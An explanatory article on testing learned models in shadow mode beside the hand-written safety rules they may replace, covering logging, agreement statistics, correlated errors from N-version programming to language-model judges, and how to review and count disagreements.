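# Replacing hand-written safety rules with learned models through shadow deployment

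## How a learned model is run beside the rule it may replace

A shadow run tests new software on the same live inputs as the software already in charge. Engineers record the new software's answers but don't act on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. The method works for almost any change to a system that makes decisions, but it matters most when the system is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can harm users, the public or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists collision avoidance in cars and hospital ventilators among the examples. A bank's fraud controls are a borderline case because the harm is mostly financial, but banks face the same engineering problem when they replace one decision-making component with another.

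Many safety functions began as hand-written rules. A rule has an explicit condition and always gives the same answer for the same input. For example, a car brakes if the distance to the obstacle ahead, divided by the closing speed, is less than 1.5 seconds. A bank blocks a card payment above $500 from a country where the customer has never paid before. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when systolic blood pressure falls below 90. These thresholds are illustrative, and real ones vary by car, bank and ward. The rule that currently makes the decision is called the *rule baseline*.

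The *candidate model* is the learned model that engineers propose as the rule's replacement. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past examples, so nobody writes the model's condition by hand. The model usually outputs a score, such as a 0.83 probability that a payment is fraudulent. Before comparing the model with a rule, engineers have to pick a cut-off above which the score counts as firing, and changing that cut-off changes every comparison that follows.

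### What organisations gain and give up

A single threshold causes both missed emergencies and false alarms. The blood-pressure alarm does not sound for a patient whose pressure has fallen from 150 to 95 in an hour, but it does for a healthy patient who normally runs at 88. Raising the threshold catches the first patient but also causes more false alarms like the second. The main attraction of a learned model is that it can in principle reduce both kinds of error at once, because it uses the trend, the pulse and the patient's history together.

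Banks have complained most about false alarms. In 2024 the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, issued its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. The statement describes members running money-laundering rules even though they produce almost nothing useful, because supervisors expect a rule for every known warning sign. The group also doubts that tuning helps, because lowering an existing threshold by a tenth, the usual way to look for missed cases, is unlikely to find many.

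Hand-written rules also require upkeep. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems and heard how hand-written filters accumulate. One engineer thought removing old filters was too risky even after the underlying model had improved, because it might cause failures elsewhere. Others described bounds set by a former colleague that no one still on the team could interpret. Most of these rules had been added around learned models, so replacing a rule with a model does not by itself stop rules from accumulating.

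The main drawback of replacing a rule with a learned model is that the model is harder to understand and check. Engineers can check a conventional component against its written specification. According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. Training can also teach a model to use the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. And because training usually minimises the average error, it tends to make a model more accurate on common cases but less accurate on rare ones. This is a problem for safety functions because the cases in which they should fire are nearly always rare.

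### The steps of a shadow run

One of the clearest descriptions of how to run two versions side by side comes from ordinary software engineering. GitHub built the library *Scientist* (2015) while rewriting the code that controls who may open which repository. Neither version of that code was a learned model, but nearly the same setup works for running a learned model beside a rule.

The serving system duplicates each live request and sends one copy to the rule and one to the learned model. Cloud providers now sell this as a standard feature. AWS, for example, sends the duplicate to the shadow model in real time and returns only the production model's answer to the calling application. The rule and the learned model must also use data from the same moment. If the rule reads an account balance at noon and the model reads it a few seconds later, after another payment has cleared, they are working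 from different data and a mismatch between their outputs is meaningless.

Both components then run. GitHub randomises which goes first, so that any advantage from running second does not always fall to the same one.

The system acts only on the rule's answer, which makes the test safe. Engineers disconnect the candidate from the brake, the payment switch or the pager. If the old code crashes, Scientist passes the error on as usual, but if the new code crashes, it only records the error. A candidate can also alter the system under test by writing to a shared database or clearing a cache, so GitHub confines the tool to operations that only read data. Even an isolated candidate uses computing time. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes pausing shadow models when the prediction service is under pressure. This protects customers,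 but it can leave gaps in the record at the busiest times, which may not resemble quieter ones.

The system logs both answers under one identifier, along with whatever an engineer will need to explain a difference between them. GitHub's records include the user, the repository, both results, both running times and the order of execution. When comparing a rule with a model, it is also useful to log the model's raw score and the version of each component. At Uber a shadow run typically lasts days or weeks, and a busy service may log only a sample of its predictions.

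Finally, the identifier lets engineers match each pair of answers to what happened afterwards. A collision shows up within seconds. Fraud takes longer to show up. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that feedback arrived at least two weeks late and sometimes never. When outcomes are slow, people can supply the answer instead. *Shadow mode deployments*, a blog post by the practitioner nlathia, describes a team that ran text classifiers silently on live customer conversations and had staff check a sample of the decisions by hand. Within days the team had measured precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it found). Deciding which answer was right, whether by later outcome or by independent expert review, is called *adjudication*.

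### Four kinds of case

In a hypothetical example, a rule and a candidate model run side by side for a million decisions. Once the log is complete, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| Invented example | Candidate fires | Candidate silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule fires** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Rule silent** | 300 | 998,700 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 1,200 | 998,800 | 1,000,000 |

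Measures of agreement are different ratios of these numbers, and none of them can be used to tell which component was right. The 400 cases in which the two differ are the ones worth reading. A random 1 per cent sample of the million decisions would include only about four of them, so logging matters a great deal. GitHub's arrangement avoids this problem by counting every comparison but storing the details only of mismatches.

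How to handle the 400 mismatches depends on why the rule is being replaced. GitHub wanted its new permissions code to behave exactly like the old, so its engineers investigated each mismatch, fixed the cause and reran the comparison until none remained. Usually the new code was at fault, but occasionally the bug was in the old code or the data. That goal doesn't suit someone replacing a rule because it misses cases, since a model that matched the rule every time would miss the same cases.

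The banks take this argument much further. The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* calls the parallel run an artefact of less advanced testing, and the group's earlier statement urged regulators to reject the practice. Its members would rather test a new model on historical data against new criteria, because they think the new system should not replicate the old one. They are right that the rule is a poor standard for judging the model, but comparing the two can still find cases for adjudication without assuming that the rule is correct. The group partly concedes this when it advises banks to check the quality of the reports that the old system produced and the new one missed. Its case against parallel runs should also be read with some care, because it is an industry body arguing for lighter oversight of its members' own models.

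### Where the shadow run comes in the sequence

A shadow run is normally the second of four stages. In the first, *replay*, engineers run the candidate model on stored inputs from past operation. Replay can cover years of rare events in an afternoon, but stored data can differ from what the live system will supply. Several engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had encountered data leakage, where a model trains on information that does not yet exist at the moment of decision. They typically discovered it only after deployment, when live predictions were wrong. A shadow run exposes this kind of error before anyone relies on the model's output, because live inputs cannot include future data.

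After the shadow run, the candidate takes control of a small share of live cases in a *canary release*, and then of all cases. The code for a canary release can look identical to the code for an A/B test, but the two differ in purpose. According to nlathia, a staged rollout aims to reach everyone safely, while an experiment compares two variants and keeps the better one.

Uber, which has more than 400 active uses of machine learning and makes over 15 million predictions a second at peak, follows this order. Its *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes mandatory checks before production, including tests on historical data. Uber then releases the model to a small share of traffic and rolls it back automatically if error rates, delays or processor load pass set limits. In 2025 shadow testing covered over 75 per cent of the company's critical online uses, and Uber planned to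 cover all of them by the end of that year.

Uber offers two kinds of shadow test. In one, a team writes its own comparison logic, which takes effort. The other runs automatically and, at the time of writing, mainly checked for drift, a shift in the overall pattern of a model's predictions. Two components can produce the same pattern and still disagree about individual cases. In the invented example, a candidate that fired on 1,000 decisions would look identical to the rule by that measure even if it had picked a different 1,000. Uber's coverage figure counts deployments that had a shadow test, so it doesn't show how many of those tests would have caught the difference. Uber is also mostly comparing a retrained model with its predecessor, which is easier than comparing a model with a rule.

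*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier write-up of the same 18 interviews, describes how engineers use the shadow stage. One engineer in cybersecurity used it to estimate how much a new set of input features would change predictions before committing to them. Another in financial technology used it to persuade product managers and analysts that a new model deserved a place in production. A manager in advertising used it to drop weak ideas early, because trying out a single new feature could take more than three months from start to finish. The sample is small and partly drawn from the researchers' own contacts, so it shows a range of uses but not how common each one is.

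Some also found the stage insufficient. An engineer at a large cloud-computing company said that early stages do not give a good sample of how a model will behave in production. The 2024 version has a blunter wording, that there is no good idea of the model's behaviour "until production", and the paper takes its title from this remark. Recommender systems posed a harder problem, because users cannot respond to recommendations they are not shown, so a shadow model gets no clicks by which to judge it. This weakens the advice in SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, that every production-level application should have a shadow stage. The stage may still catch crashes and malformed outputs in a recommender, but it cannot measure whether people like the recommendations.

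### Only the acting system has consequences

The problem with recommenders shows a limit of every shadow run. Only the rule's decisions take effect, so people and other systems never respond to the candidate's.

In the invented example, the limit affects the two kinds of disagreement differently. On the 300 decisions where only the candidate fired, nobody intervened, so engineers can see what followed. If 40 of those payments later turn out to be fraudulent, the rule missed 40 frauds that the candidate flagged, which is evidence in the candidate's favour. The evidence is weaker for a car. A crash after the candidate logs a "brake" that is not carried out shows that danger was present, but engineers cannot tell from the log whether braking would have prevented the crash or caused a rear-end collision instead.

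The 100 decisions where only the rule fired are harder to judge, and in these cases handing control to the model would remove an existing protection. If nothing bad happened after the car braked, the bank blocked the payment or the nurse came, it could mean either that the alarm was false or that the intervention worked. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* when outcomes exist only for the cases that the acting system allowed to proceed. Someone has to judge the other cases by different means, such as a reviewer's opinion or a phone call to the cardholder.

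Sequential decisions add a further complication. Once the rule has braked, the car is slower, and the candidate's next input comes from a situation that the rule created. Engineers call this an *open-loop test* because the candidate's output does not change what happens next. If the candidate would have braked half a second earlier, or steered instead, the test does not show what would have followed. It also does not show how people would react. A candidate that fires 1,200 times where the rule fired 1,000 would send a ward a fifth more alarms, and a silent log cannot show whether the nurses would start to ignore them.

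## What agreement with the rule proves

The simplest summary of a shadow log is the share of decisions on which the rule and the candidate gave the same answer. In the invented run of a million decisions, both fired on 900 and neither fired on 998,700, so they agreed 99.96 per cent of the time. Even a candidate that never fired would have agreed with the rule 99.9 per cent of the time, because the rule fired on only 1,000 decisions. Where emergencies are rare, almost any component that rarely fires will score well on overall agreement.

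### Measuring agreement

Makers of medical tests have long faced the same difficulty. Often no perfect test exists, so they have to compare a new test with an older one that is sometimes wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these tests, discourages makers from relying on overall agreement alone. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends two figures instead, and both apply directly to a rule and a candidate model.

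*Positive agreement* is the share of the rule's firings in which the candidate also fires. Here it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. *Negative agreement* is the share of cases without a rule firing in which the candidate also does not fire. Here it is 998,700 out of 999,000, or 99.97 per cent. The rule fired in only 75 per cent of the candidate's 1,200 firings, so a report has to state which system's firings are the denominator. The FDA also wants a confidence interval with each figure. For 900 out of 1,000, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 88 to 92 per cent.

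Analysts also use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two components would reach by chance if each fired at its usual rate but at random. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the chance agreement, the formula is:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The rule fires in 0.1 per cent of decisions and the candidate in 0.12 per cent, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.001 × 0.0012 + 0.999 × 0.9988, or about 0.9978. Observed agreement is 0.9996, so kappa is (0.9996 − 0.9978) / (1 − 0.9978), or about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the candidate that never fires, observed and chance agreement are both 0.999, so kappa is 0.

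Kappa identifies the useless candidate but is unreliable for choosing between plausible ones. The table adds two more invented candidates that, like the original, disagree with the rule 400 times in the million.

| Candidate | Rule firings missed | Extra firings | Overall agreement | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 300 | 99.96% | 90% | 99.97% | 0.82 |
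| Only misses | 400 | 0 | 99.96% | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Only adds | 0 | 400 | 99.96% | 100% | 99.96% | 0.83 |
| Never fires | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The candidate that only misses would drop 400 of the rule's 1,000 firings, and the one that only adds would drop none, yet their overall agreement is identical and their kappas are similar. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, a paper from inside the FDA, rejects both measures because they can hide this kind of difference. Biswas also advises against McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, because it checks only whether the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. It would find no significant difference between two tests that disagreed in all 37 cases, 19 one way and 18 the other.

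Positive agreement depends on who is in the sample. In one of the FDA's worked examples it is 90.9 per cent. Quadrupling the number of healthy people, with both tests unchanged, lowers it to 76.8 per cent, because more of the old test's positives are now false alarms that the new test does not repeat. A bank that runs its shadow test in a month with little fraud could see a similar drop without any change in the model.

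### From disagreement to error

Suppose that every decision has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Let *a* be the share of decisions in which both components are wrong, *b* the share in which only the candidate is wrong, and *c* the share in which only the rule is wrong. Then:

- the candidate's error rate is a + b
- the rule's error rate is a + c
- the disagreement rate is b + c
- the candidate's error rate minus the rule's is b − c

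The disagreement rate is b + c because the two components differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so if both are wrong, they agree.

Neither b nor c can be negative, so the size of b − c is at most b + c, which means the gap between the two error rates cannot exceed the disagreement rate. In the running example, the candidate's error rate is within 0.04 percentage points of the rule's, and nobody has to judge any cases to establish that. But a cancels out of the difference, and the log would look the same whether the two components were never wrong together or were wrong together in half of all decisions.

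The FDA's guidance includes an example in which all three quantities are known. It compares two tests on 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The tests disagree about nine people, with the new test wrong about one and the old test wrong about eight. They agree about the other 211, but both are wrong about seven of them. The new test makes 8 errors and the old one 15, a gap of seven, which is within the limit of nine. The new test missed seven people with the condition, and the old test also missed six of them, so an investigator who looked only at disagreements would find one of the seven.

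The limit on the gap also combines missed emergencies with false alarms, which a safety engineer wants to keep separate. A gap of 0.04 percentage points is 400 decisions in a million, and the rule fires only 1,000 times. Applying the same reasoning to each kind of disagreement is more useful. In 100 of the 400 disagreements, the rule fires and the candidate does not, so replacing the rule could lose at most 100 correct firings or remove at most 100 false alarms. In the other 300, only the candidate fires, so replacing the rule could catch at most 300 emergencies that the rule missed or add at most 300 false alarms. Only adjudication can show how close the real numbers are to these limits.

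### When the log contains no disagreements

Suppose instead that the candidate fired every time the rule did. A perfect record over a limited number of cases still leaves room for failures that have not yet turned up. Let p be the true probability that the candidate stays silent when the rule fires. The chance of seeing no such case in n independent firings is (1 − p)^n, and the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

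(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

With 1,000 firings and no misses, the bound on the miss rate is 0.3 per cent. Using all million decisions as n gives a bound of three misses per million decisions, which is correct but equivalent, because the rule fires only once in 1,000 decisions. The 999,000 decisions where the rule did not fire provide no further evidence about lost protection. If a rule fires ten times during a shadow run without a miss, the exact formula gives a bound of 26 per cent, however many other decisions the run includes. Getting the bound down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 firings without a miss.

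The calculation is valid only if the firings are independent, and often they aren't. If 1,000 blocked payments came from 50 fraud rings, and the candidate treats all of a ring's payments alike, the log holds closer to 50 separate tests and the bound rises to 6 per cent.

It also assumes that conditions stay the same. They change whenever engineers retrain the model, move its cut-off or edit the rule, and whenever the customers or patients change. This matters for GitHub's practice of fixing each mismatch and rerunning the comparison, because cases that engineers used to repair the candidate no longer count as a test of it, so n restarts from zero after the last fix.

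### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

If a rule and a candidate erred independently, *a* would be tiny. If each were wrong once in a thousand decisions, both would be wrong together once in a million. Engineers have relied on this reasoning to build safety-critical software. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Some advocates even proposed testing such software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating every matching output as correct. Anyone who treats agreement in a shadow log as proof of correctness makes the same inference.

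Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

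Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors, gives 127 as the expected number of inputs with shared failures if the programs had failed independently.

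About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed affected versions from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. A rule and a learned model could likewise both fail on a difficult input, such as a pedestrian who barely shows up on camera against a low sun.

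The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment had used casual classroom methods and too little testing. They also said that their own studies had found few shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA work had counted identical faults in the code and never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used development methods close to the critics' own and in which one of the critics took part. That experiment also found that failures were not independent.

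The reply is one side's account, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss. Its claim that the 1986 study's only conclusion was the rejection of independence is less convincing, because the original paper also suggested postponing the use of N-version programming where failure could endanger lives.

More testing may not resolve this for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability such systems need.

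*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The failures clustered around one geometrical mistake, which was to use the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them. Agents from several vendors made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

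Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of all the failures came from one bad program, which the other two members of a group can easily outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, on inputs where at least two of their three members were wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall on 224 programming problems, where three-way votes delivered only 43 per cent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed.

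### Shared errors between learned models

Much of the recent evidence on shared errors compares AI models with one another rather than with hand-written rules. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions that two language models both got wrong. These questions provide more information than yes-or-no decisions because two models can choose different wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared errors.

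*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in 130 models. Its measure resembles kappa but sets the chance level by each model's accuracy, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. For example, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no decisions. Even after this adjustment, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

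Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts this overlap into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.56, the three judges supplied about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

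A rule and a learned model may share fewer errors than two language models do, because they work differently, and there is some evidence for this. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading judges and a group of small open-weight ones. But that low figure may partly reflect the small judges' poor accuracy. They were right only about two-thirds of the time on a task where guessing would be right half the time, and errors made almost at random correlate weakly with those of any other component.

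Models with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. In the cases where Jev was wrong and most confident, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50 per cent would have matched.

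Some of the measured overlap in models' errors comes from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. On two of them, the answer was right but in an unexpected format. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a provisional regrading cut the error correlation among models from six laboratories from 0.43 to 0.21, though on only 41 questions. The correlation remained positive, so the evidence that the models' errors are not independent is stronger than the evidence for any particular level of correlation.

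Kim and colleagues also tested using one fallible model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of better models, because the grader marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. A team that ranks candidates by their agreement with the rule introduces the same bias, so its ranking will favour a candidate that repeats the rule's errors over one that corrects them.

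### Candidates trained on the rule's answers

Shared errors are especially likely when the candidate learned from the rule. A bank with few confirmed frauds might label its past payments with the rule's own decisions and train a model on those labels. This teaches the model to match the rule, including its mistakes, and pushes b + c towards zero. As c shrinks, the rule's errors move into a, and if the model copies the rule perfectly, a equals the rule's whole error rate. High agreement would then show that the training had worked, but would be no evidence that the rule was right.

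The same dependence can arise unintentionally. If a bank records every blocked payment as fraud unless the customer complains, or if nurses examine patients mainly when the alarm sounds, the outcome labels already depend on the rule's decisions.

A student model does not always copy its teacher completely. Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on labels produced by smaller ones, across 15 tasks. This raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1 per cent to 82.5, above their teachers' average of 79.2. Training on the correct labels instead raised it to 86.3. The gains were greater where teacher and student had made different mistakes before training.

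This only partly reassures someone replacing a rule. A language model has knowledge from earlier training that can outweigh a wrong label, whereas a fraud model trained from scratch has only the labels to learn from. A fixed rule's errors are also systematic, so a model may learn them as easily as the rule's correct answers.

### Agreement on ordinary cases, divergence on rare ones

Even a model that matches the rule almost perfectly in the log may have learned a different condition. Suppose that nearly every patient on a ward whose blood pressure falls below 90 also has a racing pulse. A model could match the blood-pressure alarm by using the pulse alone. But beta-blockers slow the heart, so when the blood pressure of a patient taking them falls, the pulse may not rise, and the rule triggers an alarm while the model does not. If such patients accounted for ten decisions in a million, complete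 disagreement about them would lower overall agreement by only 0.001 of a percentage point, and a short shadow deployment might not include any of them.

Knight and Leveson's programs show that a serious fault can be hard to detect by testing. One program used the wrong index to look up a coordinate, a gross error that caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests. Every version had matched the reference program on 200 tests in a row, which by the rule of three supports an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the failure rate. The worst version later failed 0.97 per cent of the time, which is within that bound, but a program with that failure rate would pass 200 such tests about one time in seven.

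A partial remedy is to report agreement and sample size separately for each group of patients or payments that matters. The FDA asks makers of medical tests to break down their results by relevant subgroup. In the ward example, agreement on all ten decisions about patients on beta-blockers would still leave an upper bound of 26 per cent on the disagreement rate, which at least shows how little evidence there is.

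### Where agreement is useful

Measuring agreement is a good way to expose errors in how the candidate is connected to its data. Suppose the hospital's monitors report blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, but the code that feeds the candidate converts it to kilopascals by mistake. A normal reading of 120 becomes 16, the candidate flags every patient as an emergency, and negative agreement collapses within minutes. Swapped columns, missing values that the code fills with zeros, and a reversed yes and no can cause similarly obvious drops in agreement. The rule doesn't have to be right for this check to work, as long as a correctly connected candidate would mostly agree with it. The check fails when the fault is in data that both the rule and the candidate receive. A faulty sensor, for example, sends both the same wrong reading, and their outputs may well agree.

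Agreement also limits how far behaviour can change, which is valuable when the rule has a known record. Biswas argues that high agreement between medical tests is meaningful only if the established test already performs acceptably. Suppose an independent audit of the million decisions in the running example found the rule wrong in 500 of them. With 400 disagreements, the candidate must have made between 100 and 900 errors. If the two had disagreed only 20 times, the range would be 480 to 520, and the candidate's error rate would stay close to the rule's for as long as conditions stayed the same.

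The number of disagreements also limits how much a candidate can improve on the rule. If the audit had found 5,000 errors by the rule, a candidate that disagreed with the rule 400 times could have corrected at most 400 of them and must have shared at least 4,600.

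## How to review disagreements

The running example leaves 400 disagreements for people to judge, 100 where only the rule fired and 300 where only the candidate did. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, so it is worth first removing the mismatches unrelated to either component's judgement.

### Cleaning and sorting the mismatches

Engineers can begin reviewing disagreements without deciding whether any hazard was real. They first check that both components received the same values, from the same moment and in the same units, and then rerun both on the stored inputs. If a mismatch disappears on the rerun, the likely cause is the data feed or the timing.

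Timing differences can also create mismatches when the two components agree on what to do. Suppose a car's braking rule and the candidate both run ten times a second. The rule fires at 10.0 seconds and the candidate at 10.3, for the same pedestrian. Comparing their outputs tick by tick gives three mismatches. It makes more sense to group the ticks into incidents and decide in advance how much delay still counts as a match. That delay has to be short, because a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers nine metres in 0.3 seconds.

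The team still needs to count and repair faults of this kind. A feed that drops readings when the network is busy will keep dropping them after the candidate takes over, so the team should fix it and repeat that part of the run. The 400 mismatches in the example are the ones left after this step.

Reviewers then sort the rest into three groups: the rule was wrong, the candidate was wrong, or the specification does not settle the answer. The third group might include a teenager who buys a game with a parent's card without asking. The bank wrote its rule to stop fraud, but perhaps nobody decided whether this counts as fraud. Two careful reviewers could give opposite answers without either making a mistake, and a majority vote would hide the fact that the policy is undecided. Whoever is responsible for the fraud controls should decide, write the decision down, and have reviewers apply it to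 every similar case, including those they have already judged.

Other cases stay unclear because the evidence is missing. In *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), an audit of face-recognition data, reviewers could mark a pair of images "unjudgeable", which removed it from the calculation. That does little harm if such cases are few or resemble the rest, but in a shadow log they are more likely to be the hard ones. The FDA warns that discarding ambiguous test results will probably bias the figures, and suggests calculating everything twice, once with the ambiguous results counted as positive and once as negative. The same method works for unclear cases in a shadow log, and the difference between the two results shows how much those cases matter.

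### Reading the cases

The 100 cases where only the rule fired should come first, because each may be a protection that would be lost if the rule were removed. A better average can hide many such losses. *STRAL* (2026), a study of models that screen computer-security alerts, counts gains and losses separately. In one comparison, an updated model made 3,000 detections that the original had missed, but missed 2,328 that the original had made. Overall recall would have reflected only the net gain of 672. On a stream of 8.45 million events, a stricter updating policy gained 1,935 detections and lost none, but it used 25,550 labels, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary policy.

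Within the rule-only group, reviewers should rank cases by the harm that would have followed if nothing had intervened. They should not rank by the candidate's score, because hazards that the candidate scored as safest could then be reviewed last. If there isn't time to read everything, the team can read all the severe cases and a random sample of the others, recording each case's probability of being selected. The team needs these probabilities to estimate results for the whole log.

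Reviewers should not know which component gave which answer. Someone who has spent a year building the candidate will tend to favor it in close calls. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a large review run this way. The project used a keyword rule and a learned model to count road crashes involving a pregnant person in 5,018,079 Texas police reports, which have no box for pregnancy. The rule picked out 6,840 reports containing words such as "trimester" or "expecting", and the model, a classifier called Jev, confirmed 5,333 of them. The people who checked the model's answers saw only the text of each report, in shuffled order and without the model's probabilities.

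Blinding reviewers is harder when the rule is simple. A nurse who sees a systolic pressure of 86 knows that the alarm went off. If the review set contains only disagreements, the nurse also knows that the candidate model did not fire. Including some cases where both fired prevents the second inference. The record can also reveal the answer by showing that the car slowed or a doctor arrived, so reviewers should first judge each case from a record that stops at the moment of decision. They can then look at what happened next.

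At least two people should independently read some of the same cases, so that the team can measure how consistent they are. Two of Rafe and Das's coders read the same 229 reports. On the 212 where both gave a definite answer, their kappa was 0.944, which is very high. They gave opposite answers only five times, and the study's lead settled those using the written criteria and kept the original readings on file. Counting every undecided report in the wider review against the model lowered its estimated recall only to 99.7 per cent.

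Easy cases account for much of that kappa. The two coders agreed more than nine times in ten where the model was confident either way, but only about two times in three in the middle of its range. The mismatches in a shadow log are probably more like the cases in the middle, so reviewers' consistency should be measured on those mismatches. Even then, reviewers who learned from the same guide can share a misunderstanding, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

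Each confirmed candidate error then becomes a permanent test. Engineers store the inputs, the right answer and the reason for it, and rerun the whole collection whenever they retrain the model or move its cut-off. Recording the reason helps them write variations of the test. In the Texas reports, for example, the most common source of confusion was a driver "expecting" traffic to stop, which can be mistaken for a mention of pregnancy. A retrained model could memorize a single stored sentence, so several differently worded versions make a better test. Hazards that only the candidate caught also belong in the collection, because a later version may otherwise miss them without anyone noticing.

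### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose the reviewers have finished, and someone has also determined the correct answer for every case where the rules and the model agreed, which no real team would have the resources to do. The result looks like this.

| Invented example | Decisions | Real hazards | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both fire** | 900 | 760 | 140 |
| **Only candidate fires** | 300 | 200 | 100 |
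| **Only rule fires** | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| **Neither fires** | 998,700 | 200 | 998,500 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 998,800 |

A real team would have only the two middle rows, but those are enough to compare the systems. The candidate caught 200 hazards that the rule missed and missed 40 that the rule caught, so it has 160 fewer misses overall. It raised 100 false alarms that the rule did not, and the rule raised 60 that the candidate did not, so the candidate has 40 more overall. Both differences are exact because errors made by both systems cancel out.

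*Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013) recommends the same approach for clinical trials, with every patient given both tests and only those with conflicting results followed up. This is more efficient than assigning each patient to one test or the other.

To find out whether a difference could be luck, statisticians use *McNemar's test*. Take only the hazards that exactly one component caught, 240 in all. If the two were equally good at catching hazards, each of these would be equally likely to fall to either, like a coin toss. In 240 tosses one expects 120 heads, with a standard deviation of about 7.7, and the candidate got 200. With x and y for the two counts, the test statistic is:

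(x − y)² / (x + y)

McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5 per cent of the time. For misses it is (200 − 40)² / 240, or about 107, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the candidate catching more hazards. For false alarms it is (100 − 60)² / 160, or 10, which would happen by chance about twice in a thousand runs, so the candidate does raise more false alarms too.

The two calculations need to stay separate, because pooling them makes the candidate look simply better. It was right in 260 of the 400 disagreements and wrong in 140, which gives a statistic of 36. *Compbdt*, a program for comparing two medical tests on the same patients, follows the usual practice of comparing performance on sick and healthy patients separately. Biswas's objection to McNemar's test doesn't apply here, because Biswas was criticising its use on raw disagreements, before anyone has established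 which answer was right.

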